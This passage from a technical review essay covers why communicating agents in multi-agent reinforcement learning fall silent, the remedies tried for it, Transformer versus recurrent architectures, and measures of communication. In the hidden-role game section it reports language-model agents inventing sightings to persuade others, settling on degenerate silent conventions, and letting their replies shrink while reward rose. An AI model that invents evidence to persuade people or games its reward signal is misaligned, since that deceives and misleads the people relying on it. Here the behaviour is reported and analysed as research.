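Independent tests of the losses have had mixed results. The losses worked in all 12 of Bhatt and Buro's Treasure Hunt runs. But in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) found that agents trained with the losses did little better than random guessing in a game about photographs. They say the losses need a lot of tuning for each task, so poor settings may explain part of this failure.

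A speaker can satisfy the signalling loss even if its partner ignores its messages, and a listener can satisfy the listening loss by reacting to noise. Signalling or listening alone is therefore not evidence that agents trained with these losses have a useful code.

### Messages that describe what the sender sees

Lin and colleagues removed the reward from the sender's half of the problem altogether. Each agent compresses its view into a message and then tries to reconstruct the view from that message. If φ is the list of 128 numbers into which the agent's network turns an image, and φ̂ is the reconstruction, training reduces

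‖φ − φ̂‖²,

the squared distance between the two. The message becomes a short description of the image. The other agents never see the reconstruction. They receive only the message, and learn what to do with it from the game's reward. The agents share no parameters, and they need not use the same symbols for the same things.

In the photograph game, each of two agents sees a picture from one of ten classes, such as ships or frogs, and has five steps to tell its partner which class it is. Agents without a channel stayed near random guessing, and so did agents that learned their messages from reward, with or without the losses of Eccles and colleagues. The describing agents learned to communicate. Lin and colleagues report that these agents also did better than the other methods in two grid games, one where three agents looked for a goal and another where two agents had to open a red door before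 a blue one.

The experiment with the describing agents reverses the one with a trained listener, because the sender's messages are informative from early in training and the receiver has to learn. Both changes helped without altering the reward, which supports the view that the difficulty lies in learning to send and understand messages at the same time. The evidence from the describing agents is less conclusive, however, because each agent uses the same image network for speaking and acting, so learning to describe pictures may also have helped the agents recognize what the pictures show.

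Of all the remedies, this one can most easily produce messages that the receiver doesn't use. The sender would describe its surroundings just as faithfully if nobody were listening or if the task needed no messages. The loss also favours information that helps reconstruct the image, which may not be what the partner needs. For example, a door's colour might determine whether the agents succeed but have little effect on the loss because it occupies only a few pixels.

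### Paying the sender for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded senders for changing what other agents did. For a message m, the influence reward is

c = Σ D_KL[ p(a_j | m, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ],

where the sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution gives agent j's probable actions after the actual message, and the second averages over the messages that the sender might have sent instead. D_KL measures how far apart the two are and is zero if they are the same. The sender's messages then earn αe + βc, where e is the ordinary reward from the game and α and β are weights. The receivers' actions still depend only on the ordinary reward.

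The agents played two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which each earned its own reward by collecting apples from a limited supply. An agent could gain in the short run by acting selfishly, but all would earn more if they cooperated. In both games, agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents whose messages earned only the game's reward, and they collected more in total for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the senders learned useful messages without any direct reward from the game.

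Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages must be useful to the receiver, because a receiver that trains only on the game's reward can ignore messages and should change its actions only if doing so increases its reward. The two-state game shows a gap in this argument. Suppose the sender picks its message by tossing a coin, and the receiver always takes act 1 after message 1 and act 2 after message 2. The sender has the greatest possible influence, but the pair earns only ½. The receiver has no reason to stop following the messages, because every policy earns ½ with a random sender. If state 1 occurred 80 per cent of the time, following the messages would still earn ½, but always taking act 1 would earn 0.8, so the receiver would learn to ignore the messages.

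When Eccles and colleagues tested the influence reward in their own tasks, none of their 50 runs in the digit task learned to communicate, and scores in Treasure Hunt did not improve significantly. They point out that, for a given listener, the most influential way of speaking doesn't depend on what the speaker has seen. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the speaker to vary its messages with the situation, so the listener has nothing to learn from.

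The difference between the two groups' games may explain their opposite results. In Cleanup and Harvest, a sender could help others without earning anything for itself, much like the number-sharing agents with individual rewards. The influence reward gave it an incentive of its own to communicate. In the digit task and Treasure Hunt, the agents shared every reward, so senders already benefited from helping others. This explanation supports the view that the original rewards discouraged communication in Cleanup and Harvest. But the games differ in many other ways, and the influence reward could also have helped senders in Cleanup and Harvest discover a code.

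### Listening and speaking in a hidden-role game

Even language models, which share a language from the start, can fail to use it well. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a simplified version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter. Each agent was a copy of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that uses a recurrent network instead of a Transformer.

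The crew's reward for winning or losing reveals little about any one message or vote, since a crewmate can vote correctly in a game that its team loses. The researchers added feedback on both listening and speaking. Between messages, they asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for, and recorded the probability π(q|τ) that it gave to the true imposter, q. The listening loss is

L = −log π(q|τ),

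which is large when a crewmate gives the imposter a low probability. For speaking, they added up these probabilities over all living crewmates to get a total, B, and rewarded each message by the change in B since the previous survey. Suppose three crewmates each give the imposter a probability of 0.3, and after a message the figures are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. B has risen from 0.9 to 1.4, and the speaker earns 0.5.

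Crews trained with all of this won about twice as often as crews trained only on the game's reward. Most of the gain came from the listening loss. The speaking reward added comparatively little because crewmates that had learned to listen already shared their suspicions without it. When the researchers took a model that had already learned to identify imposters and trained it only on the game's reward, it soon went back to voting at random.

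The joint exploration problem does not easily explain that relapse, because the model had its language and listening skills from the start. Poor credit assignment is a better fit. However, the listening loss also reveals the imposter's identity after every message, which the game's reward does not. The doubled win rate therefore reflects the combined effect of better feedback and extra information.

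Crewmates could also win without talking. In some runs where all of them learned at the same time, they stopped speaking during discussions and sent only blank lines. The imposter was then the only player who spoke, so they voted it out and won nearly every game. This is informative silence, and it worked very well against that imposter. Sarkar and colleagues call it degenerate because it would fail as soon as the imposter learned to keep quiet or a crewmate didn't know the convention. They prevented it by keeping one crewmate fixed while the others learned. Counting messages would have suggested that communication had collapsed, although the rewards favoured silence under those training conditions.

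The speaking reward gives no credit for messages that change no one's beliefs, so it discourages useless messages. But it rewards persuasion even when the evidence is false. The trained crewmates sometimes invented sightings to get the real imposter ejected. Their messages showed whom they suspected but didn't reliably report what they had seen.

### The same idea in six more games

A larger study, by a different group from the one behind Dr. MAMR, reached similar conclusions about feedback. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained single players in six hidden-role games, using only wins and losses as feedback. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, for instance, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38.

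Feedback on specific skills worked better. In the game Avalon, players vote on who should go on a mission. The researchers had the other players vote before and after reading the trained agent's message, and gave the agent extra reward if the votes moved in the intended direction. The agent couldn't earn this extra reward by talking to players who ignored it. All five models trained this way became better at getting the intended result.

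Influence helps a team only if the speaker is right. In a test without any training, Zhang and colleagues told models on the good side in Werewolf to keep track of who might be a wolf, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, won 21 per cent of games with neither instruction, 30 per cent with the tracking instruction, 12 per cent with the influence instruction and 34 per cent with both. An agent that persuades others without a sound view of who the wolves are can get its own teammates ejected. The larger Qwen2.5-7B, however, improved from 24 to 33 per cent with the influence instruction alone.

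The researchers then trained all the good players together, rewarding them for identifying roles and influencing votes, and used the win rate only as a check. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100. The new rewards may not account for all of that rise, because the earlier runs, which rewarded wins and losses, had trained one player among fixed partners instead of a whole side. Players trained together can also settle on a private convention, as Sarkar and colleagues found. A similar policy for nine players won between 72 and 96 per cent of games against nine other models, but those models played only the wolves. Testing for a private convention would require replacing some of the good players.

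In Avalon, the evil side can still win at the end if one of its players, the Assassin, correctly names a player called Merlin. When the researchers trained the Assassin on wins and losses alone, its reward rose while its replies shrank, often to a brief agreement. Most of what it said in the discussions had little effect on its reward, which depended almost entirely on the final guess.

### Matching remedies to explanations

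The table lists what each remedy changed and which explanation its success supports.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the channel (DIAL) | Sender learns from the receiver's error | Game reward, final channel | Learning fails, or credit is too vague |
| Signalling and listening losses | Each agent has a reason to do its half | Game reward, separate agents | Learning fails |
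| Reconstructing observations | Sender learns without reward | Game reward, receiver's objective | Learning fails |
| Trained listener | Receiver starts with a code | Game reward, channel | Learning fails |
| Influence reward | Sender gains by changing others' actions | Receiver's reward | Rewards favour silence, or learning fails |
| Shared instead of individual reward | Sender gains from a teammate's success | Model, tools, prompt | Rewards favour silence |
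| Feedback on beliefs in Among Us | Frequent, specific feedback on listening and speaking | Rules for winning | Learning fails, or the objective gives poor credit |
| No division by number of turns | Weight of long and short attempts | Reward for a correct answer | Objective favours passivity |

The influence reward is the most ambiguous remedy because it changes both the sender's incentives and its learning signal. Testing it in the same game with shared rewards and with individual rewards would help separate these two explanations. If it helped only with individual rewards, incentives would be the more likely cause of the silence.

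Two explanations also apply to the Assassin, one to its silence and the other to its learning. It grew quiet because the game gave it little reward for talking. It was the only one of four Avalon roles to improve steadily when trained on wins and losses alone, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how much of its reward depended on a single decision. The other three roles earned their rewards through a mixture of talking, voting and concealment, so a win or loss gave them little indication of which messages had helped.

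## Whether Transformers avoid the collapse

Much of the early research on learned communication used recurrent networks, while newer systems often use Transformers, the design behind most large language models. The idea that this change could by itself prevent the collapse combines three separate claims. The first is that a Transformer trained from scratch makes a better policy than a recurrent network. The second is that agents of any design gain from reading messages through attention, the Transformer's central operation. The third is that agents do better if they start as pretrained language models, which are usually Transformers. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the other two.

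### How each network carries the past

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state h, and updates it at every step from the new observation o and any incoming message m:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t, m_t).

Any information a recurrent agent needs later has to survive every update to its state in between. The two most common recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, have gates that control how much of the state each update overwrites.

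A Transformer keeps a separate record of each recent input and looks back over all of them. It computes a query q for the current step and a key kᵢ for each recorded input, and then gives each input the weight

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The output is a weighted average of what the network has recorded about the inputs. If there are two inputs and their scaled scores are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network can reach an input from 1,000 steps ago as directly as the latest one, provided that both fit in its context, the stretch of history it can hold.

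Attention over messages applies the same calculation to teammates instead of past steps. In TarMAC, as Wittner describes it, each sender attaches a key to its message, and each receiver compares that key with its own query to decide how much weight to give the message. CommNet, an older method, averages the messages. In ATOC, each agent first decides whether it needs to communicate, then forms a group with nearby agents. Attention filters out noise, but the agents must score every pair of sender and receiver, which means 12 pairs for four agents and 240 for sixteen. After comparing 29 publications, Wittner concludes that no communication method is best for every problem.

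### Longer memory, but no easier credit

Transformers could help agents communicate by remembering messages for longer, and perhaps by linking a message to a much later reward. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, tested these two abilities separately in single agents. They define a task's memory length as how far back an agent must remember, and its credit assignment length as how many steps pass before the best action has earned more than the others would have. Many older test tasks required both abilities, so the researchers built mazes that could require long memory without long credit assignment.

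Transformers solved tasks that required remembering an observation from 1,500 steps earlier. They did not improve long-term credit assignment, and they needed too much data even for tasks with only short delays.

Suppose a scout sends a message at step 10 and the listener needs it at step 200. A Transformer may help the listener remember the message, but the scout still has to learn from a reward that arrives 190 steps after it sent the message. In the two-state game, the message, the act and the reward come in one step, so a longer memory would make no difference.

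### Why the flat point remains

Let w stand for all the adjustable weights in both agents' networks. In the two-state game, the reward J depends on w only through the four probabilities p, q, x and y. The chain rule of calculus therefore gives

∂J/∂w = ½(x−y)(∂p/∂w − ∂q/∂w) + ½(p−q)(∂x/∂w − ∂y/∂w).

When the agents babble, p = q and x = y, so both terms are zero. This holds for a GRU, a Transformer or any other network whose probabilities vary smoothly with its weights. In larger games too, the reward is flat in the weights wherever it is flat in the policy's probabilities, so no architecture can remove a babbling point.

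The architecture does affect how quickly agents leave once they are slightly away from that point. Write u for p−q and v for x−y, as before. Let g_s be the length of the gradient of u with respect to the sender's weights, which measures how far a small change in those weights can separate its messages. Let g_r be the same quantity for v and the receiver. With separate networks and very small steps, u changes at the rate ½g_s²v and v at the rate ½g_r²u, so the pair escapes exponentially at the rate

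½ g_s g_r.

When the agents adjust the four probabilities directly, g_s and g_r are both √2 and the rate is 1. If both networks were half as sensitive, the rate would be a quarter. Escaping from differences of 0.01 would then take about 18.4 units of training time instead of 4.6, if the sensitivities stayed constant. Quadrupling the learning rate would offset this slowdown. Using the same learning rate for both designs in an experiment could therefore make a slow network look like one that cannot learn a code.

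An architecture can also change where training starts, because some networks begin with larger chance differences in how they respond to different inputs. If the sender and receiver share weights, an update to one also changes the other, which speeds up the escape if the two changes are compatible and slows it if they conflict. Random sampling adds noise to the gradient, and the network determines what kinds of policy that noise can produce. These factors could all affect whether the agents learn a full code, a partial code or none before the researchers stop the run.

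Uneven states are harder to overcome. In the 80:20 game, once the receiver always takes the same act, the sender's gradient is zero across a whole plateau. A different network might cross the plateau faster by chance, but no network would get a direction from the reward. Extra losses, such as those that make agents signal, listen or describe what they see, can provide a direction because the chain-rule argument covers only the reward.

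### What attention does before messages mean anything

Attention adds a third factor to the two-state formula. Suppose that the receiver gives the sender's message a weight of α and that its other inputs reveal nothing about the state. In a simple version where the weight scales the receiver's response to the message, the reward becomes

J = ½[1 + α(p−q)(x−y)].

The slope of J with respect to α is ½(p−q)(x−y), which is zero while the agents babble. The receiver therefore can't learn from the reward which sender to attend to until some sender's messages carry information and the receiver has begun to use them. α also scales the sender's learning signal. With four incoming messages weighted equally, α is ¼, the same as with plain averaging. If the receiver shifts its attention to the useful sender, α can rise towards 1 and learning speeds up. But if it turns away from a noisy sender and α drops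 to 0.01, that sender learns 25 times more slowly than under averaging. Attention can thus strengthen a code that has started to form, but it can also hold back a sender that hasn't yet learned to send useful messages.

Pruning messages could make the collapse worse. The system in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores how important each message is to each receiver and drops those below a threshold. A dropped message cannot affect the receiver's actions, so the sender gets no feedback through it. The system also uses Transformers to write messages and choose actions, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes to its results.

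*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) provides a more informative test with a method named MARC. The agents are GRUs and use attention only to construct their messages. MARC adds a loss for predicting an agent's next observation from its earlier observations and messages, which encourages informative messages even before they bring any reward.

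In one of their games, four agents hunt two moving prey on a grid of 49 squares. The team gains 20 when at least two agents catch a prey together, and loses 2, 3 or 4, depending on the version, when one tries alone. If we ignore the small penalty for each step, the average reward for an attempt is positive only if a partner joins in more than 9, 13 or 17 per cent of the time. The same difficulty arises in the climbing game, where actions that depend on a partner look bad while the partner is untrained.

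MARC and CommNet earned positive rewards at all three penalties. TarMAC and another method, MASIA, did so only at the lowest penalty. CommNet uses no attention, so attention was neither necessary nor sufficient for success in this game. CommNet did poorly in some other tasks, where MARC was more consistent.

It is unclear how much of MARC's success comes from attention and how much from the extra loss. When Pina and colleagues removed the loss in one combat task, they compared the agents' messages but not their win rates. With the loss, the numbers in the messages ranged from about −4 to 4 instead of −10 to 10, and their differential entropy fell from 2.07 to about 1.29. The researchers take this as a sign of more precise messages, but differential entropy falls whenever the numbers shrink, even if they carry the same information. If the researchers used natural logarithms, shrinking the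 range from ±10 to ±4 would lower it by 0.92, more than the observed drop of about 0.78.

### Networks that join the agents together

Some Transformer systems make coordination easier by changing what the agents know when they act. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes two of them, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) and a successor, CommFormer. MAT's encoder relates the agents' information to one another, and its decoder then chooses their actions one at a time, so each choice can depend on earlier ones. CommFormer also learns which agents should be connected.

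Choosing in order would make the climbing game much easier. If agent B can see agent A's choice and has learned its best replies, A earns 11 from bold, 7 from medium and 6 from safe. Bold then looks best to A, though it looked terrible when B chose at random. But this benefit comes from letting B see A's choice, and agents with recurrent networks could also choose in order.

Other systems learn their messages from gradients that flow back from the receivers' actions, much as recurrent agents did in DIAL in 2016. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), Transformer agents learn this way, with no separate loss for the messages, which they exchange with their neighbours for four rounds before they move. These gradients can help a sender whatever kind of network it uses.

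### A Transformer speaker and listener

A better test of Transformers as policies would use separate networks for the speaker and listener, with no gradients crossing the channel. In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) tried this with the Differentiable Inter-Agent Transformer (DIAT). Despite the method's name, no gradients pass from listener to speaker, and each trains with PPO on a shared reward.

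In the simplest game, the speaker sees a letter and sends characters one at a time until the listener names the letter or time runs out. With four letters and two characters, the pair learned a code easily. With ten letters and three characters, they learned to represent nine of the letters. In a much larger version, they found consistent messages for only a small fraction of the letters, although accuracy was still rising when training stopped.

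The pair also learned to describe six shapes in two colours, using a code with some internal order. A red T was "ee" or "eee", a blue T "aa" or "aaa", a red horizontal line "bb" or "bbb", and a blue one "cc" or "ccc". A Transformer speaker and listener can therefore develop a structured code from reward alone.

In the hardest task, an observer saw where a survivor was on a grid of nine squares and sent a three-character message to a rescuer that could not see its surroundings. Each character had three possible values, so the 27 possible messages were more than enough to name every square, but the observer learned to communicate only two regions of the grid. The rescuer reached the survivor in 65 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for a baseline that the paper doesn't define. When Bhardwaj added an obstacle at a random position, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, and the agents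 never settled on a stable code.

Bhardwaj's explanation resembles the joint exploration problem. A message can acquire a meaning only if it coincides with successful rescues slightly more often than average. The speaker and the listener then reinforce each other's use of it, but a few unlucky collisions with the obstacle can break the link between the message and its meaning. The Transformers in this experiment thus faced the same difficulty as earlier networks. Because Bhardwaj didn't train recurrent agents on the task, the experiment cannot show whether recurrent agents would have done better or worse.

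### Trouble specific to Transformers

Transformers have their own training problems. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2020) found standard Transformers hard to optimise with reinforcement learning. Their version, GTrXL, made training more stable by moving the normalisation step and adding gates that control how much each layer changes its input.

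Another problem is attention entropy collapse, in which the attention weights concentrate on very few inputs and training becomes unstable. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) studied it in supervised learning in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. In a communicating agent, such a collapse could lock attention onto one teammate. A weight α changes with its own score at the rate α(1−α), so a teammate whose weight is almost zero would regain attention very slowly. The same slowdown keeps a silent sender silent. Neither paper studied communicating agents, so the link to silence remains a hypothesis.

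A pretrained Transformer can also fail to learn from reward. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested BERT, an early language model, as a single agent that had to read a game's written instructions. Its rewards had not risen significantly after 1.5 million steps of PPO. EMMA, a more specialised network, learned the same task with the same training setup. EMMA also used BERT and relied heavily on attention, so neither can explain the failure by itself.

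Despite these difficulties, researchers now routinely train Transformer language models by reinforcement learning, including the number-sharing teams, which did very well under a shared reward. But those models started with capable policies and a shared language, so their success is weak evidence that a small Transformer could invent a code from random weights.

### Agents that already share a language

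Pretrained language is the most plausible way to prevent babbling because it changes the starting point. Suppose a listener already interprets the sender's words well enough for x−y to be 0.8. Even if the sender's messages don't depend on the state at first, so that p = q, the slope of J with respect to p is 0.4, so the sender can improve immediately by making them depend on it.

This advantage comes from knowing a language rather than from attention. Sarkar and colleagues trained RWKV, a recurrent language model, to play Among Us, and its crewmates could discuss their suspicions in English. To find out whether Transformers add anything, researchers would have to compare recurrent and Transformer language models trained on the same text.

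A shared language does not ensure that agents learn to use it well. In the maze task of Jha and colleagues, the models were normally trained on scripted examples before reinforcement learning. Without those examples, reinforcement learning improved the four-agent teams only modestly, and they had no significant advantage over four agents that had trained alone and could not talk. The examples taught the models how to explore as well as how to report, so the teams trained without them may have lacked skill at exploring rather than at communicating.

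Large teams remained difficult even after successful training. Agents that had trained in teams of four on the number task still did much better than the alternatives in teams of eight and twelve, but every method struggled with sixteen. One agent then has to collect fifteen numbers from its teammates, keep track of whose they are and wait until it has them all. The researchers give an upper limit for this kind of task. If each transfer of a number works with probability r, a team of N succeeds with a probability of at most

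N·r^(N−1).

With r at 0.8, sixteen agents can succeed at most 56 per cent of the time, although four agents could in principle always succeed. Attention gives a model access to every message in its context, but an agent's failure to send, read or record even one message correctly can still make the answer wrong.

Transformers can fall silent too, and the clearest examples are language models that could already talk. Many of the number-sharing agents stopped sending messages under individual rewards, and the reasoner that Zhang and colleagues studied went idle during training. None of these agents needed to invent a code, so the joint exploration problem is a poor explanation for their silence. The proposed causes, individual rewards in the first case and division by the number of turns in the second, lie outside the network, so a better architecture would not remove them.

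These cases refute only the claim that Transformers are immune. Neither experiment included a recurrent model, so the results don't show whether Transformers fall silent more or less often than recurrent networks.

### Changing only the architecture

No published experiment appears to have swapped a recurrent network for a Transformer in the same communication game while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence is a footnote in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's game, a sender describes an object with several attributes and a receiver has to reconstruct it. GRUs learned to play, LSTMs took longer, and the researchers were "unable to adapt Transformers to successfully play our game". They don't say what they tried, so the cause may have been poor settings rather than anything inherent in Transformers.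 Recurrent networks remain a standard choice for such games. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), for example, uses GRUs in a setup it describes as about as "vanilla" as any in the field.

In *Emergent Communication with Attention*, Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023) trained both LSTM and Transformer agents on the same game, but for a different purpose. The speaker saw an image of two items of clothing and sent two symbols, and the listener had to pick the matching image from 15 candidates. Within each architecture, some agents could shift their attention between parts of the image, while others, with the same number of parameters, saw only an average of the parts. When both speaker and listener could shift their attention, their codes worked better for new combinations of items.

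Ri and colleagues decline to compare the LSTMs with the Transformers because the two designs differ in too many ways. They also report only the ten agents in each condition that generalised best, so readers cannot tell how many runs failed. Even among the successful Transformer pairs, some symbols had no consistent meaning. In a harder test of one pair, with 45 candidates, messages containing such symbols succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for all messages.

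A controlled experiment would need a game where recurrent agents sometimes learn to communicate and sometimes don't. Treasure Hunt is suitable because 28 per cent of Eccles and colleagues' ordinary runs beat the best score without a channel. The researchers could vary one thing at a time, keeping the game, reward, channel, parameter count and set of seeds the same in every condition. They would also put equal effort into tuning the learning rate and entropy bonus for each architecture, since identical settings could favour one of them.

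| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| GRU or Transformer policy | How agents read messages, random starting weights | The policy's architecture matters |
| Average of messages or attention over them | Policy architecture | Selective reading matters |
| Random or pretrained starting weights | Architecture | Prior knowledge matters |
| Untrained or trained partner | Architecture of the learning agent | Learning together is the obstacle |

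Before training the agents together, the researchers should check that each network can do its own half of the task. *TexRel* (2021) did something similar when comparing several sender and receiver designs. It trained each half separately on correct examples, then trained the promising ones together. Without this check, a Transformer that cannot handle the grid might be mistaken for one that cannot learn a code.

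The number of seeds matters as much as the experiment's design. If 28 per cent of the GRU runs succeeded, an experiment with 50 seeds per condition would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference only if about 55 per cent of the Transformer runs succeeded. Detecting a rise from 28 to 38 per cent with the same reliability would take roughly 340 seeds per condition. The researchers would also have to report every run and train those with flat learning curves for longer, because an agent that is slow to escape babbling can look like one that has failed permanently.

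The condition with a trained partner would help explain any advantage Transformers had over GRUs. If Transformers did better only when both agents were untrained, they would probably be helping with the joint exploration problem. If they also did better when one partner already knew a code, they might simply be better at the treasure-hunting task itself.

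## How to measure whether agents communicate

To study silent agents, researchers need a way to tell which runs ended in communication. The simplest measures describe only what the sender transmits. Better ones show whether the receiver responds, and the most demanding show whether communication increases the agents' reward. Agents can get a perfect score on a simple measure without benefiting from the channel.

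### What the sender transmits

The message rate is the proportion of opportunities on which an agent sends a non-blank message. If message 2 is the blank in the two-state game, the rate is (p+q)/2. A rate of zero means the agent never speaks, but an agent that repeats one word at every step has a rate of 100 per cent and also conveys no information.

Entropy detects this repetition. It is

H(m) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

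which comes to 0 bits if the agent always sends the same message and 1 bit if it uses two messages equally often. But an agent that picks its messages by tossing a coin also gets 1 bit. Some researchers instead calculate the entropy separately for each observation o and take the average, H(m|o). A low value can mean that the sender has a fixed word for each situation, or that it has the same word for all of them. Lowe and colleagues therefore conclude that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening.

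The difference between the two entropies, I(o; m) = H(m) − H(m|o), is the mutual information between observation and message, the quantity behind the signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues. In the two-state game it equals

h₂((p+q)/2) − ½h₂(p) − ½h₂(q), where h₂(z) = −z log₂ z − (1−z) log₂(1−z).

Chance inflates estimates of the mutual information between observations and messages. If there are K kinds of observation, M messages and N samples, a babbling sender, whose messages are unrelated to what it observes, will appear to convey roughly (K−1)(M−1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With 100 kinds of observation, 20 messages and 10,000 samples, that is 0.14 bits. Shuffling the messages between episodes and repeating the calculation shows how much to expect from chance.

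High mutual information also doesn't mean the messages are useful. A sender could describe the colour of a wall, or report something the receiver can already see. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) addresses the second problem by scoring whether senders preferentially mention things the receiver doesn't yet know.

Another measure, context independence, tests whether each concept has its own symbol. For each concept c, the researcher finds the message m_c that indicates c most strongly, then averages p(m_c|c) · p(c|m_c) over all concepts. A one-to-one code scores 1. A sender that alternates between two synonyms for every concept scores ½, although a receiver could still identify the concept every time.

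### Messages that predict the sender's own act

In many games the sender also acts, so it can use messages to announce what it will do. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a,

SC = Σ p(a,m) log [ p(a,m) / (p(a)p(m)) ].

A low score doesn't rule out signalling, because a sender scores zero if it accurately reports an observation that has no bearing on its next action. A high score does show a link between messages and behaviour, but Lowe and colleagues found in their experiments that this link can arise by accident.

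The agents played games defined by a payoff table, with two, four or eight actions per player. They could send messages without penalty, choosing from a set of 4, 6 or 10. In each round, one agent sent a message and the other replied. Both then acted at the same time and received their own payoffs, which could differ.

In the first experiments, the payoff tables stayed the same in every round, and the agents never learned to communicate. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. Speaker consistency was zero in this game, even though announcing a plan would seem useful. The agents still earned 1.5 on average, the most a pair can average. Each had settled on one action, which its partner could learn to respond to from the rewards alone. In purely competitive games, the agents kept switching actions, and their messages were also uninformative.

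Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs every round to make partners harder to predict, and communication seemed to emerge. With two actions, context independence was 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages, and one agent appeared to announce its next action clearly. The table gives speaker consistency under four training conditions, using natural logarithms, so 1 bit is about 0.69.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
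|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random messages instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output stays untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Replacing the delivered messages with random ones made little difference in the larger games too. Speaker consistency stayed high even when the part of the network that produces messages kept its random starting weights, so agents can score high on this measure without any incentive to signal.

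The cause was that messages and actions shared layers. An agent's action output separates actions with a linear boundary in the last hidden layer, so training arranges that layer's values according to the action the agent will take. The message output reads the same layer. Suppose one value in the layer is +1 before action 1 and −1 before action 2, and a random weight turns these into a 73 per cent and a 27 per cent chance of sending message 1. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is already 0.11, even though the messages are untrained. Separate networks remove most of the link because the message network is not trained to sort situations by action.

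The effect also occurred with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the last five rounds. With two actions, speaker consistency was 0.169 in ordinary training, 0.195 when random messages were delivered, and 0.016 with separate networks.

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

To find out whether a receiver listens, a researcher has to change the message while holding everything else fixed. The causal influence of communication measures how much the receiver's action probabilities then change. One version gives each of the M possible messages the same probability and calculates

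C = average over o of (1/M) Σ D_KL[ π(a|o,m) ‖ π̄(a|o) ],

where o is now the receiver's observation, the sum runs over the messages, and π̄ is the receiver's average policy across them. In the two-state game this equals h₂((x+y)/2) − ½h₂(x) − ½h₂(y).

Lowe and colleagues' printed formula weights each message by how likely the sender is to choose it in that round. A perfectly consistent sender has only one possible message per round, so its measured influence would be zero even if the receiver always obeyed. Giving every message the same probability avoids this problem.

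At least in the smallest games, the senders varied their messages enough that the measure could have detected a response. With two actions, the entropy of the messages within a round averaged 1.116 out of a possible 1.386. Even so, changing the message had virtually no effect in 89 per cent of rounds with two actions, 98 per cent with four and 99.9 per cent with eight. The reported average influence values are 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303, but the scale starts at the logarithm of the number of messages instead of at zero. Subtracting that logarithm leaves 0.022, 0.005 and 0.

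The rewards are consistent with this. With two actions, agents averaged 1.43 when they received real messages throughout training and 1.42 when they received random ones. Lowe and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict what an agent's partner would do. Leaving out the partner's message barely reduced the networks' accuracy, since the visible payoffs already provided most of the same information.

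Jaques and colleagues also use the sender's own message probabilities in their influence reward. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) explains that the average of this reward is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action. This measures how much influence the sender actually has, while the uniform version measures how the receiver would respond to any message. For a silent sender with an attentive receiver, the first is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. For the rare fire that a sender reports perfectly, they are 0.08 bits and 1 bit. One weakness of the uniform version is that it may include symbols that the receiver never encountered in training and reacts to arbitrarily.

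Influence can also take time to appear. A warning may change a robot's route ten steps later but not its next step. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of messages and following the receiver for several steps. For language models, *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) measures how one message changes the receiver's probabilities for possible answers, with the task and earlier conversation held fixed. It then checks separately whether the message corrected an answer or reinforced a shared error. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies the distinction between signalling and listening to language models that exchange internal numbers instead of text.

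Access to the receiver's network also allows a quick test for complete deafness. If every weight on the message input is zero, no message can have an effect. Nonzero weights, however, are weak evidence that the receiver uses messages. In the random-payoff games, the message weights were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, which the agents did use.

### Why correlation is not enough

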